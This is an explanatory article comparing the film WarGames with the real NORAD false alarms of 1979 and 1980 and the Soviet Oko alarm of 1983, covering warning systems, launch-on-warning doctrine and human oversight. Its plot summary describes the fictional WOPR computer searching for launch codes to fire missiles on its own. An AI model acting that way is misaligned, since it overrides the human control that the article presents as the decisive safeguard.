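# WarGames and the real nuclear false alarms of 1979 to 1983

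## The film's scenario and how missile warning worked

*WarGames* is an American thriller about a military computer whose simulated nuclear war looks real on the screens of the US warning headquarters. Lawrence Lasker and Walter F. Parkes wrote it, John Badham directed it, and it opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. In 1979 and 1980, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that collects and assesses warnings of air and missile attack, several times reported Soviet missiles that did not exist. In September 1983, less than four months after the film's release, a Soviet satellite system reported nonexistent American missiles. Some parts of the film's plot resemble these events more closely than others.

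### The plot in six links

Much of the story takes place in NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It runs through six links:

1. In a surprise drill, many Air Force launch crews refuse to turn the keys that fire their missiles. Engineers at NORAD conclude that the people are the weak point and give control of the launch centres to a computer, WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), also called Joshua.
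2. David Lightman, a Seattle teenager trying to find a games company's computer, reaches WOPR by telephone instead, guesses a password and starts a game named Global Thermonuclear War.
3. WOPR's simulation of a Soviet attack appears on NORAD's warning screens as a real attack.
4. The officers believe it and prepare to retaliate.
5. Lightman and Stephen Falken, the scientist behind WOPR, persuade them to wait until the American bases under attack confirm an impact. Every base answers unharmed.
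6. WOPR, with its game still running, searches for the launch codes in order to fire the missiles by itself. It stops only after it has run through every war plan it holds and found no winner in any of them.

Only the third link is a false alarm in the ordinary sense. The first and the last are about who, or what, may fire.

### From the sensor to the president

No single machine in the real warning system of 1980 did everything WOPR does. After the false alarms of June 1980, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater examined that system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), divided it into sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication lines that process and carry the data, and command posts where officers decide what the data mean.

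Satellites were the first to detect a launch, by the infrared glow of the burning rocket motor. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) wrote that the satellites could detect a launch within seconds, but command posts had to wait some minutes for a computer to process the raw signal. Radars then tracked the missile in flight. Pave Paws radars covered submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs) off the east and west coasts, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. Land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) would first be picked up by the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System in Alaska, Greenland and Britain.

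An ICBM needed about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and by Borning's figures the northern radars could detect it within 15 minutes of launch. SLBMs took less time. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), one early system for detecting submarine launches off the North American coast gave only three to seven minutes of warning. In October 1979, Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, received a false report of such a launch. He wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

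The data then travelled to four command posts: NORAD itself; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and the NMCC's alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws fed all four posts directly. Every other sensor fed only NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results on. NORAD also sent out its own analysis of any submarine attack, so a duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon could compare two computations of it, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD in Cheyenne Mountain. This matters for the film's third link because a simulation mistaken for real data inside NORAD could corrupt NORAD's computation while the one directly from the sensors showed no attack.

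NORAD's computers were far less advanced than WOPR, which learns from its own games. Hart and Goldwater reported that the system in use dated from a 1968 plan and had come on line only in 1979. Its largest machines belonged to a Honeywell series that, Borning noted, was designed in the mid-1960s mainly for batch processing, which means working through a queue of jobs. A Defense Department memorandum on the false alerts, published by the National Security Archive, nevertheless argued that short missile flight times made a "semi-automated" warning system necessary to combine the sensors' reports and present them to the national leadership for decision.

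Between the display and any decision stood a series of conference calls among the command posts, at three levels.

The lowest level of conference, the Missile Display Conference, was routine and took place almost daily. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also reacted to natural phenomena with a similar infrared signature.

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159, or about twelve a day, in the first half of 1980. Another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with detections that might have meant a threat to North America. NORAD's commander ended each one by judging whether a threat existed.

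If the commander thought a threat possible, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to help the forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off. The senators listed four of these conferences for 1979 and 1980. SAC's duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines without waiting for a conference. Hart and Goldwater defended that authority because the bombers had very few minutes to escape and starting their engines did not send them on an attack.

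The third level, the Missile Attack Conference, brought in the president. As of October 1980, no one had convened one. Only the president could order a launch, a point that Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a critic of US nuclear policy, stressed in a 2019 report, according to Warrior Maven. The real chain thus had a human in the loop at several successive points, meaning that a person had to judge the information or give the order before the system acted. The senators also wanted to keep the command that judged whether an attack was under way separate from the command that would respond to it, whereas WOPR does both jobs.

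### Why a second kind of sensor matters

Hart and Goldwater called the pairing of satellites and radars "dual phenomenology." The satellites detect heat and the radars detect solid objects, so whatever triggers a false alarm in one is unlikely to trigger one in the other. In October 1960, before the United States had such satellites, the early warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, by Borning's account. The moon reflects radar, but a heat sensor would not detect it as a rocket motor.

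Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor falsely showed an attack in one of every 10,000 ten-minute periods. If the errors were independent, both would do so in the same period only once in 100 million. Borning accepted that a simultaneous false alert was very unlikely in normal circumstances, but he warned that engineers become less certain that their assumptions about independence hold in a very complex system. The check also takes time. Radar confirms an ICBM attack about halfway through the missiles' flight, leaving some 15 minutes for everything else. The check also guards only against sensor errors. If a computer further down the line is at fault, officers have to find out what the sensors themselves are reporting.

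### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

How much a false alarm matters depends on how a country plans to respond to a warning of attack. Launch on warning, as Borning defined it, means firing missiles because sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Riding out an attack means absorbing the strike and retaliating only after positive verification that it has taken place. In *WarGames*, the officers move toward launch on warning in link 4, and Falken persuades them to do something close to riding out the attack in link 5. The related term launch under attack has no settled meaning. Some authors use it as a synonym for launch on warning, while others reserve it for launches after stronger confirmation, either from redundant sensors or from actual explosions.

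The case for launching on warning rested on improvements in missile accuracy. Borning cited an older Soviet missile accurate to 1,400 metres and a newer one accurate to 350 metres, close enough to threaten even a hardened silo. A country that waited might lose its land-based missiles, but if it fired at once, the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos. Submarines at sea were not vulnerable in this way, but US doctrine required bombers, submarines and land-based missiles each to be able to retaliate. The danger of launching on warning was that a computer error could start the war.

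American officials kept the option of launching on warning but said little about it. A SAC general, Ellis, testified that the country had this option and must maintain it. In May 1983, a month before the film opened, General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a Senate committee that the Soviets had "no assurance that we will ride out the attack", then declined to say whether the United States was moving towards a launch-under-attack strategy. Blair testified that US forces were already "operationally geared for launch on warning". The National Security Archive says a launch-under-attack option entered the war plans in the late 1970s. It also reports Blair's view that the option weakened older safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress.

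One proposal came fairly close to the film's first link. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested that if American submarines ever became vulnerable, a system could launch about 50 Minuteman missiles on the evidence of redundant infrared satellites alone. The procedure would be fixed in advance, and the national leadership would only have to judge that a massive attack was under way. The missiles could fly unarmed until they received a coded command. Borning objected that this system did without the second kind of sensor, and that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and might well fire back without knowing they were unarmed.

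Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, understood that a president also had little time, only three to seven minutes, to order retaliation, according to a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit that was pending when Borning wrote argued that so short an interval left the president no time to decide, and that a launch-on-warning capability therefore unlawfully handed the president's powers to subordinates.

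### What the screenwriters heard at NORAD

Lasker and Parkes came across this argument in person. They had started with a story about a dying genius and a gifted delinquent, and months of research led them to computers. In MovieWeb's *The super-producer talks about the film he co-wrote 25 years ago*, Parkes says that research included the Stanford Research Institute, Hughes Research and NORAD. The RAND computer scientist Willis Ware assured them that an outsider could plausibly reach a NORAD computer by telephone.

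Lasker kept pestering an Air Force public information officer, who eventually let the two writers join a VIP tour of NORAD. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalled that the real command post was much less exciting than the set they later built. At the end of the tour, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, invited them for a drink. Lasker remembered him as delighted with the film's message about keeping humans in the loop. Hartinger told them the Defense Department was always pressing him to "get humans out of the loop so we can move faster". He added that there had been some false alarms, and that he slept well knowing he was in charge. The writers modelled the film's General Beringer on him and gave the opposing view to the engineer McKittrick, who urges the general to take people out of the loop.

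Lasker is the only source for Hartinger's remark about the Defense Department, and he recounted it decades later. The department's memorandum on short flight times makes pressure for speed believable. Pressure to remove people is harder to confirm, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown argued the opposite after the June 1980 alarms, telling Carter that the country must keep trusting "the human element" of the warning system.

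The date of the conversation matters more because it determines whether the script could have drawn on the real alarms. Lasker placed most of the research in 1979. But according to the U.S. Air Force's official 1983 biography, *General James V. Hartinger*, he took command of NORAD in January 1980, after a post with the Twelfth Air Force in Texas. If he spoke to the writers as NORAD's commander, as Lasker remembers, they met in 1980 or later. Lasker's account can stand with this correction, since he dated only "most" of the research to 1979. An excerpt on Barnes & Noble's site from *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, also describes the pair as still working on the screenplay in 1980.

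By then the alarm of November 1979 had happened and had been in the newspapers. Whether the June 1980 alarms had also happened depends on the month of the visit, which Lasker does not give. His phrase "some false alarms" could refer to just the November alarm and Odom's false submarine launch, both of which came before Hartinger's arrival. The film's third link looks much more like November 1979, when simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live warning displays, than June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused the alarms. The Denver newspaper Westword has stated outright that the June alarms inspired the film. The dates make that possible, but neither writer mentions a chip in these interviews.

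## False attacks on NORAD's screens, 1979 and 1980

### 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the warning displays inside Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a recorded test simulation that had somehow entered the live system. David Wright (2015) wrote in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the screens showed the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. As designed, NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

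Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memorandum to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the data were false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's command post called a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of the three levels. Within 60 seconds, officers there and at SAC had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes and did not escalate the alarm.

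Ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. The fighters carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within minutes, according to *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a State Department cable to the NATO allies. Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association wrote that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account deserves more weight on this point because he gave it in a secret memorandum the same month and admitted other mistakes in it, including the launch of the command post.

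Sources differ on the size of the false attack. The National Security Archive's 2020 collection of documents on the false warnings puts it at 1,400 ballistic missiles. Brown's figure of over 200 covers only submarine-launched missiles, so both figures can be right. Some accounts give 2,200, but that number comes from a story that is probably about events in June 1980.

The reported lengths differ because they cover different intervals. According to the Air Force history page *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran on the live system for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident that no attack was under way. Brown's six minutes is the time until the conference reached its judgment.

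### Why "the wrong tape" is disputed

The first newspaper reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a NORAD staff member for loading a training tape by mistake. Borning similarly wrote that someone had wrongly connected a test computer to the live system. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation crossed into the regular warning display in a way nobody could explain.

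General Hartinger, by then NORAD's commander, reported on the investigation in a March 1980 letter, which the National Security Archive has published. After four months of tests, his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The unexplained entry of test data into the live warning system was a worse problem than one person loading the wrong tape would have been, because NORAD was testing new software on equipment connected to that system without knowing every path between them. Its officers had seen the danger beforehand. They told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had asked for a separate test computer, but the request had failed for lack of funds.

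In November, Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer without coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, during trials of a new Pave Paws radar, a computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, acting on a mistaken instruction, set a switch to the wrong position and sent out test data as real.

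Officers recognised both errors immediately. For the second test, NORAD had warned every user 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open. These new precautions helped people catch the mistake but did not keep test data off the live lines. Hartinger's letter, which promised "stringent safeguards" against a repetition, went out eight days later.

### Brezhnev's protest

The November alarm reached the newspapers within days. Defense officials told reporters that the alert had been "deemed insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials", in the words of a report excerpted by NTI as *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). This statement, presumably meant to reassure, alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote secretly to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters.

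NATO was due to decide in December on new nuclear missiles for Europe, and the State Department warned the allies that Moscow might use the incident to weaken support for the missiles. The American reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the draft reply was "kindergarten stuff". In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans would not also worry about a similar false alert on the Soviet side. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

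### The 46-cent chip

The alarms of 1980 had a different cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the communications multiplexer, which assembled the messages for transmission. In late May, the chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

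A field that should have read 000 could therefore become 002, 200 or 220, and the receiving screen would show that many missiles. In binary, zero is 0000 and two is 0010, so a single wrong bit can turn a zero into a two. Pavel Podvig pointed out in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that the official explanation does not account for two of the false counts, 9,000 missiles on 28 May and six on 6 June.

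The messages carried no error check. The simplest check, a parity bit, adds one bit to each digit so that the number of ones is always even. If the sender had calculated it before the message reached the faulty chip, a zero changed from 0000 to 0010 would have arrived with an odd number of ones, and the receiving machine could have rejected it. Parity misses two wrong bits in the same digit, such as a zero changed to 0110 (six). A cyclic redundancy check, which calculates a longer check number from the whole message, catches many more errors. NORAD added both checks after June.

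NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed clear throughout, as Brown explained to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Unlike the November false attack, which had appeared at NORAD itself, the June one appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, and NORAD had no display showing what it was sending them.

The first sign came on 28 May. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

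### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The second failure lasted much longer. Podvig reconstructed it from Brown's memorandum, the Hart-Goldwater report and a NORAD chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The sources disagree on some details. The times below follow his reconstruction and are in Eastern Daylight Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. |
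| 2:27 | SAC sends its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared. SAC changes its orders, probably telling crews to stop the engines but stay aboard. |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards the screen shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed. |
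| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false. |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert. |

Borning writes that about 100 B-52 crews started their engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, but a watch officer held it there, according to a Pentagon fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

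Officers told the Senate investigators that they disbelieved the screens because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's decision to raise the level of the conference ten minutes after calling it is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig found this "way too generous", since NORAD had already judged the data false and the higher conference set further forces in motion, including the Pacific Command's plane, which took off.

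Published lengths for this alarm range from about three minutes to 32. Borning writes that officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, and Reginald Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. NORAD took roughly that long to report that its sensors showed nothing. Brown's figure of 32 minutes covers the time from the first false number to the end of the Threat Assessment Conference. The longer figure measures the alarm better, because false missiles kept appearing and aircraft kept responding long after the first all-clear.

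### 6 June 1980

NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping the fault would recur so that engineers could find it. It also installed a program to catch any false message. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the program failed to stop the false messages. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the Maryland post's showed 2,020.

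SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. This time the Pentagon called only a Missile Display Conference, which ended four minutes after the first false number, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes. Podvig thought it was hard to justify that delay, or the decision to sound the alarm at all when everyone knew the system was producing errors.

Engineers then traced the fault to the chip but were not completely certain. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

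### Which night was Brzezinski's call?

The best-known story about these alarms appears in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, who heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski. At three in the morning, Odom woke Brzezinski by telephone to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and check that SAC was getting its planes off the ground. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour.

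Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to November 1979. The National Security Archive gave that date in 2012, and UPI (2019) reported that the missiles appeared on NORAD's screens at 3 a.m. that day. Kimball dated the call to 3 June 1980, and most details support that date. The June alarm ran from 2:25 to 2:58 a.m., which left time for three calls, whereas the November alarm lasted only six to eight minutes. SAC's crews started their engines in June but not in November. SAC's false counts in June, 200 submarine-launched missiles and then 2,020 ICBMs, add up to 2,220, very close to Odom's second figure. Odom was also following events that night. The National Security Archive's 2020 collection quotes him on the Pentagon's conference call of 3 June: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

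That remark also gives some reason for doubt. If Odom made it to Brzezinski, to whom he reported on these alarms, it would have been an odd thing to say after three calls in the same night. Gates was retelling someone else's recollection, which could have become mixed up with Odom's own 4 a.m. call in October 1979 about a single missile off Oregon. June 1980 is the more likely date, but the evidence does not prove it.

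The Archive suggested in 2012 that Pentagon officials had hidden Brzezinski's call from reporters in November when they said nobody senior had been notified. They could not have done so if the call came in June.

### Repairs and responsibility

NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the main system did not return to normal operation until November 1980. By then, as Hart and Goldwater reported, the line-checking message no longer had the format of an attack report. It reported only the state of the lines, and any message containing missile numbers set off an alert in NORAD's command post. NORAD also got a display showing what it was sending. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A test centre separate from Cheyenne Mountain began work in September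 1980. NORAD had wanted such a centre before the November 1979 alarm. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, later put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities at over $16 million.

Officials disagreed about how far the blame extended beyond the chip. Richard DeLauer, an under secretary of defense, brought a copy of the failed circuit board to a hearing and testified that the fault lay in the communications equipment and had nothing to do with how the Pentagon bought its computers (House Committee on Government Operations, *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981). GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed poor management and the attempt to adapt inadequate computers to NORAD's work. The GAO told Congress that the Air Force had accepted a deficient system in September 1979 and that the significant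 failures followed.

Computer and communications faults were rare compared with other causes of false indications. Every routine conference in Hart and Goldwater's count came from something a sensor had detected or from changes to the sensors. NORAD officers estimated that the faults produced false information two or three times a year, but they had kept no records before June 1980. Yet such faults caused two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences the senators listed, those of 9 November and 3 June. The other two followed a falling rocket body, which prompted Odom's October call, and a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles in March 1980.

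### Did the system work?

After the November 1979 false alarm, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the system allowed human judgment to override computer mistakes. In June 1980 he called the situation "very serious" and admitted that he had lost more confidence in the computers. In a memorandum quoted by Time, he still promised that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. He expected more false alerts and relied on what he called human safeguards, the people who read the data. The Pentagon stressed that the sensors and NORAD's main computer had both worked without error in June. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater agreed that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognized that the data were false and prevented any irrevocable step.

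In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan treated the same events as a failure of the organisation and as "normal accidents", the kind that complex systems produce in ordinary operation. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape and so avoided asking what was wrong with the design. Sagan also thought the timing had been lucky, because officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

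The Soviet launch of March 1980 shows that this was a realistic worry. It came between the two false attacks and caused a Threat Assessment Conference without any computer fault. Wright made a similar point about November 1979, when low tension helped people doubt the warning. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan weeks later.

Brown was right that people caught every error. They could because SAC and the Pentagon had direct sensor data to check the false numbers against. Sagan's criticism is stronger on what happened between the alarms. Test data got through again after Brown had told Carter it could not, and the program installed after 3 June failed three days later. Odom also did not trust the military to review the problem alone, and in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission. He also wanted forces that could survive an attack and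 respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

The third link in the plot of *WarGames* had already happened in November 1979, though no intruder started it and no machine could launch a missile. Bartholomew compared the warning computer to a burglar alarm, with no direct role in any decision to retaliate.

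## The Soviet satellite alarm and Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

During the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors worked, so officers could check the false warnings against sensor data. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite picked up sunlight and a computer classified it as American missiles. This false alarm came from the sensor system itself, so the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had much less to check it against.

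### How Oko detected a launch

The Soviet Union began developing satellites to detect American ICBM launches in the early 1970s and put the system, called Oko ("eye"), on combat duty in 1982. Unlike American satellites, which looked down on the whole Earth, Oko's satellites looked at the Earth's edge, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space. Geoffrey Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, explains that this view also reduced false alarms, because light from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air before it reached the satellite.

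Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that carried it nearly 40,000 km above the Earth. According to Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), a satellite could see a missile against space only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's engine burned out. Each satellite could therefore watch usefully for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. The full design had nine, so that several could watch the same missile fields from different positions and the sun was unlikely to blind them all at once. In September 1983 seven were working, and for part of the day only one of them had the fields in view.

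The main telescope fed an infrared detector, and a computer on the ground processed and classified the signal. Smaller telescopes sent the operators a wide-angle picture that they could inspect for themselves.

The satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried explosive charges that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

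### How sunlight could pass as a launch

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the error as follows:

1. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, above a dark northern Europe, looking across the Arctic towards the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.
2. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite lined up. A line from the satellite to Malmstrom, continued into space, would have met the sun.
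3. Clouds high above Malmstrom lay above much of the air that normally absorbed infrared light at this low angle.
4. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction. In this alignment they acted as mirrors and sent many times more of it towards the satellite.
5. The detector registered a bright infrared source like a rocket's exhaust, and the computer reported a launch. As other clouds caught the sun, it reported more.

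The three authors said they were guessing that the clouds were there. The Soviet investigation reportedly reached a compatible conclusion, that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator and views the missile fields from a second angle. Forden suggests the Soviets did this simply to avoid sun glint. But Podvig's history shows they had registered the orbital position in 1981, so the 1983 alarm can at most have sped up an existing plan.

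### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov, 44, was a software engineer and deputy head of the department that handled the system's combat algorithms. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he also regularly took 12-hour shifts in command at Serpukhov-15, Oko's secret control centre south-west of Moscow, to stay familiar with the system.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up red. The computer rated the detection as highly reliable. The system then reported more launches, five in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), which draws on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Some 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov's post on the mezzanine. He ordered them over the intercom to sit down and get back to work. "I had legs of cotton", he recalled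 in an interview printed by the Sun Journal.

The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the visual picture showed no launch. Petrov told the command post of the early-warning army, the next level up, that the alarm was false. He had reached that judgment less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001).

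Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the computer apparently sent the warning to the General Staff automatically, before Petrov gave his assessment. Some versions of the story instead have Petrov refusing to pass the warning on.

### His reasons, and what he could not know

Petrov's main reason for reporting a false alarm was the number of missiles. His superiors had told him many times that an American first strike would be massive, and "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, and he knew that the system was new and had flaws.

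Several accounts, including a short one in Physics Today, add that ground radar showed nothing, but this could have helped Petrov very little when he made his decision. Soviet radars could detect a missile only once it rose above the horizon, which left at most 15 minutes of warning, whereas the satellites were supposed to give about 30. A real missile would therefore have been invisible to radar for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov decided in five, so the lack of radar detections could only support his judgment later.

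Petrov could not know that sunlight had caused the alarm or that no more launches would appear, and he could not be sure that American planners shared his view of how a war would begin. "I had a funny feeling in my gut", he told Hoffman. His best argument also relied on luck, since the number of false launches depended on how many clouds happened to reflect sunlight. Forden thinks that if the system had reported hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake.

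Low tension had helped American officers doubt their screens in November 1979, but tension was high when Petrov faced his alarm. On 1 September, Soviet fighters had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. That spring, US Navy aircraft on simulated bombing runs had probably crossed Soviet-claimed territory in the Kuril Islands, according to State Department papers described by the National Security Archive (2018). The same collection records the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, warning a West German politician that the person at the nuclear button "could be a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict".

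### Praise, then a reprimand

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, praised Petrov at first. Petrov said he was also promised a reward, but he never received one. A high-level commission investigated the alarm for the defence minister, and Petrov's questioners pressed him on why he had not recorded events as they happened. According to RFE/RL, his superiors later reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post. He retired early and afterwards had a nervous breakdown.

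Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat, because the alternative was to admit that the army had rushed a faulty system into service. He said in 2004 that if he had received an award, "someone would have had to take the rap", probably including the influential scientists who designed Oko. Only Petrov's word supports this account of the investigators' motives, but the commission's finding about the software shows that the fault was not his.

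### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

Bruce Blair, whose work on accidental nuclear war the National Security Archive (2019) describes as major, thought this false alarm was the closest the United States had come to such a war. He believed the whole Soviet system expected an attack in 1983 and was ready to respond very quickly. If Soviet leaders had been told that missiles were coming and had only minutes to decide, he thought they would have retaliated.

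Podvig thinks that Petrov made the right call but that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". Part of his argument is that the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above Petrov, and only the General Staff could start the launch procedure. He knows of no evidence that any of them was preparing to treat the alarm as real.

Podvig, who told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button", also bases his case on Soviet launch procedures. By his account, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The political leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to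 fire.

This procedure followed from a choice made around 1970, when the Soviet Union rejected launch on warning after a government commission recommended riding out an attack. The country had no radars near American territory, so radar confirmation would have left its leaders little time. In the early 1980s it began moving towards launch under attack, here meaning a launch only after explosions had occurred.

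By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* states that the Soviet command system was built on launch on warning. Podvig once held a similar view. His 1994 work *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* called launch on warning an important part of both countries' deterrence. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book he edited in 2001, listed it among the main Soviet options. He changed his mind largely because of Gennady Khromov, a former official of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, who explained that the Russian term often translated as "launch on warning" meant a launch after the first warheads had landed.

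Yet even under the procedure described in the 2001 chapter, a launch that night would have been unlikely. No one could give a launch order without a "missile attack" signal, and that signal went out only after radars had confirmed what the satellites had seen. There were no missiles for the radars to detect. The leaders could have had the signal generated by hand, but the chapter describes that as a step towards a deliberate first strike.

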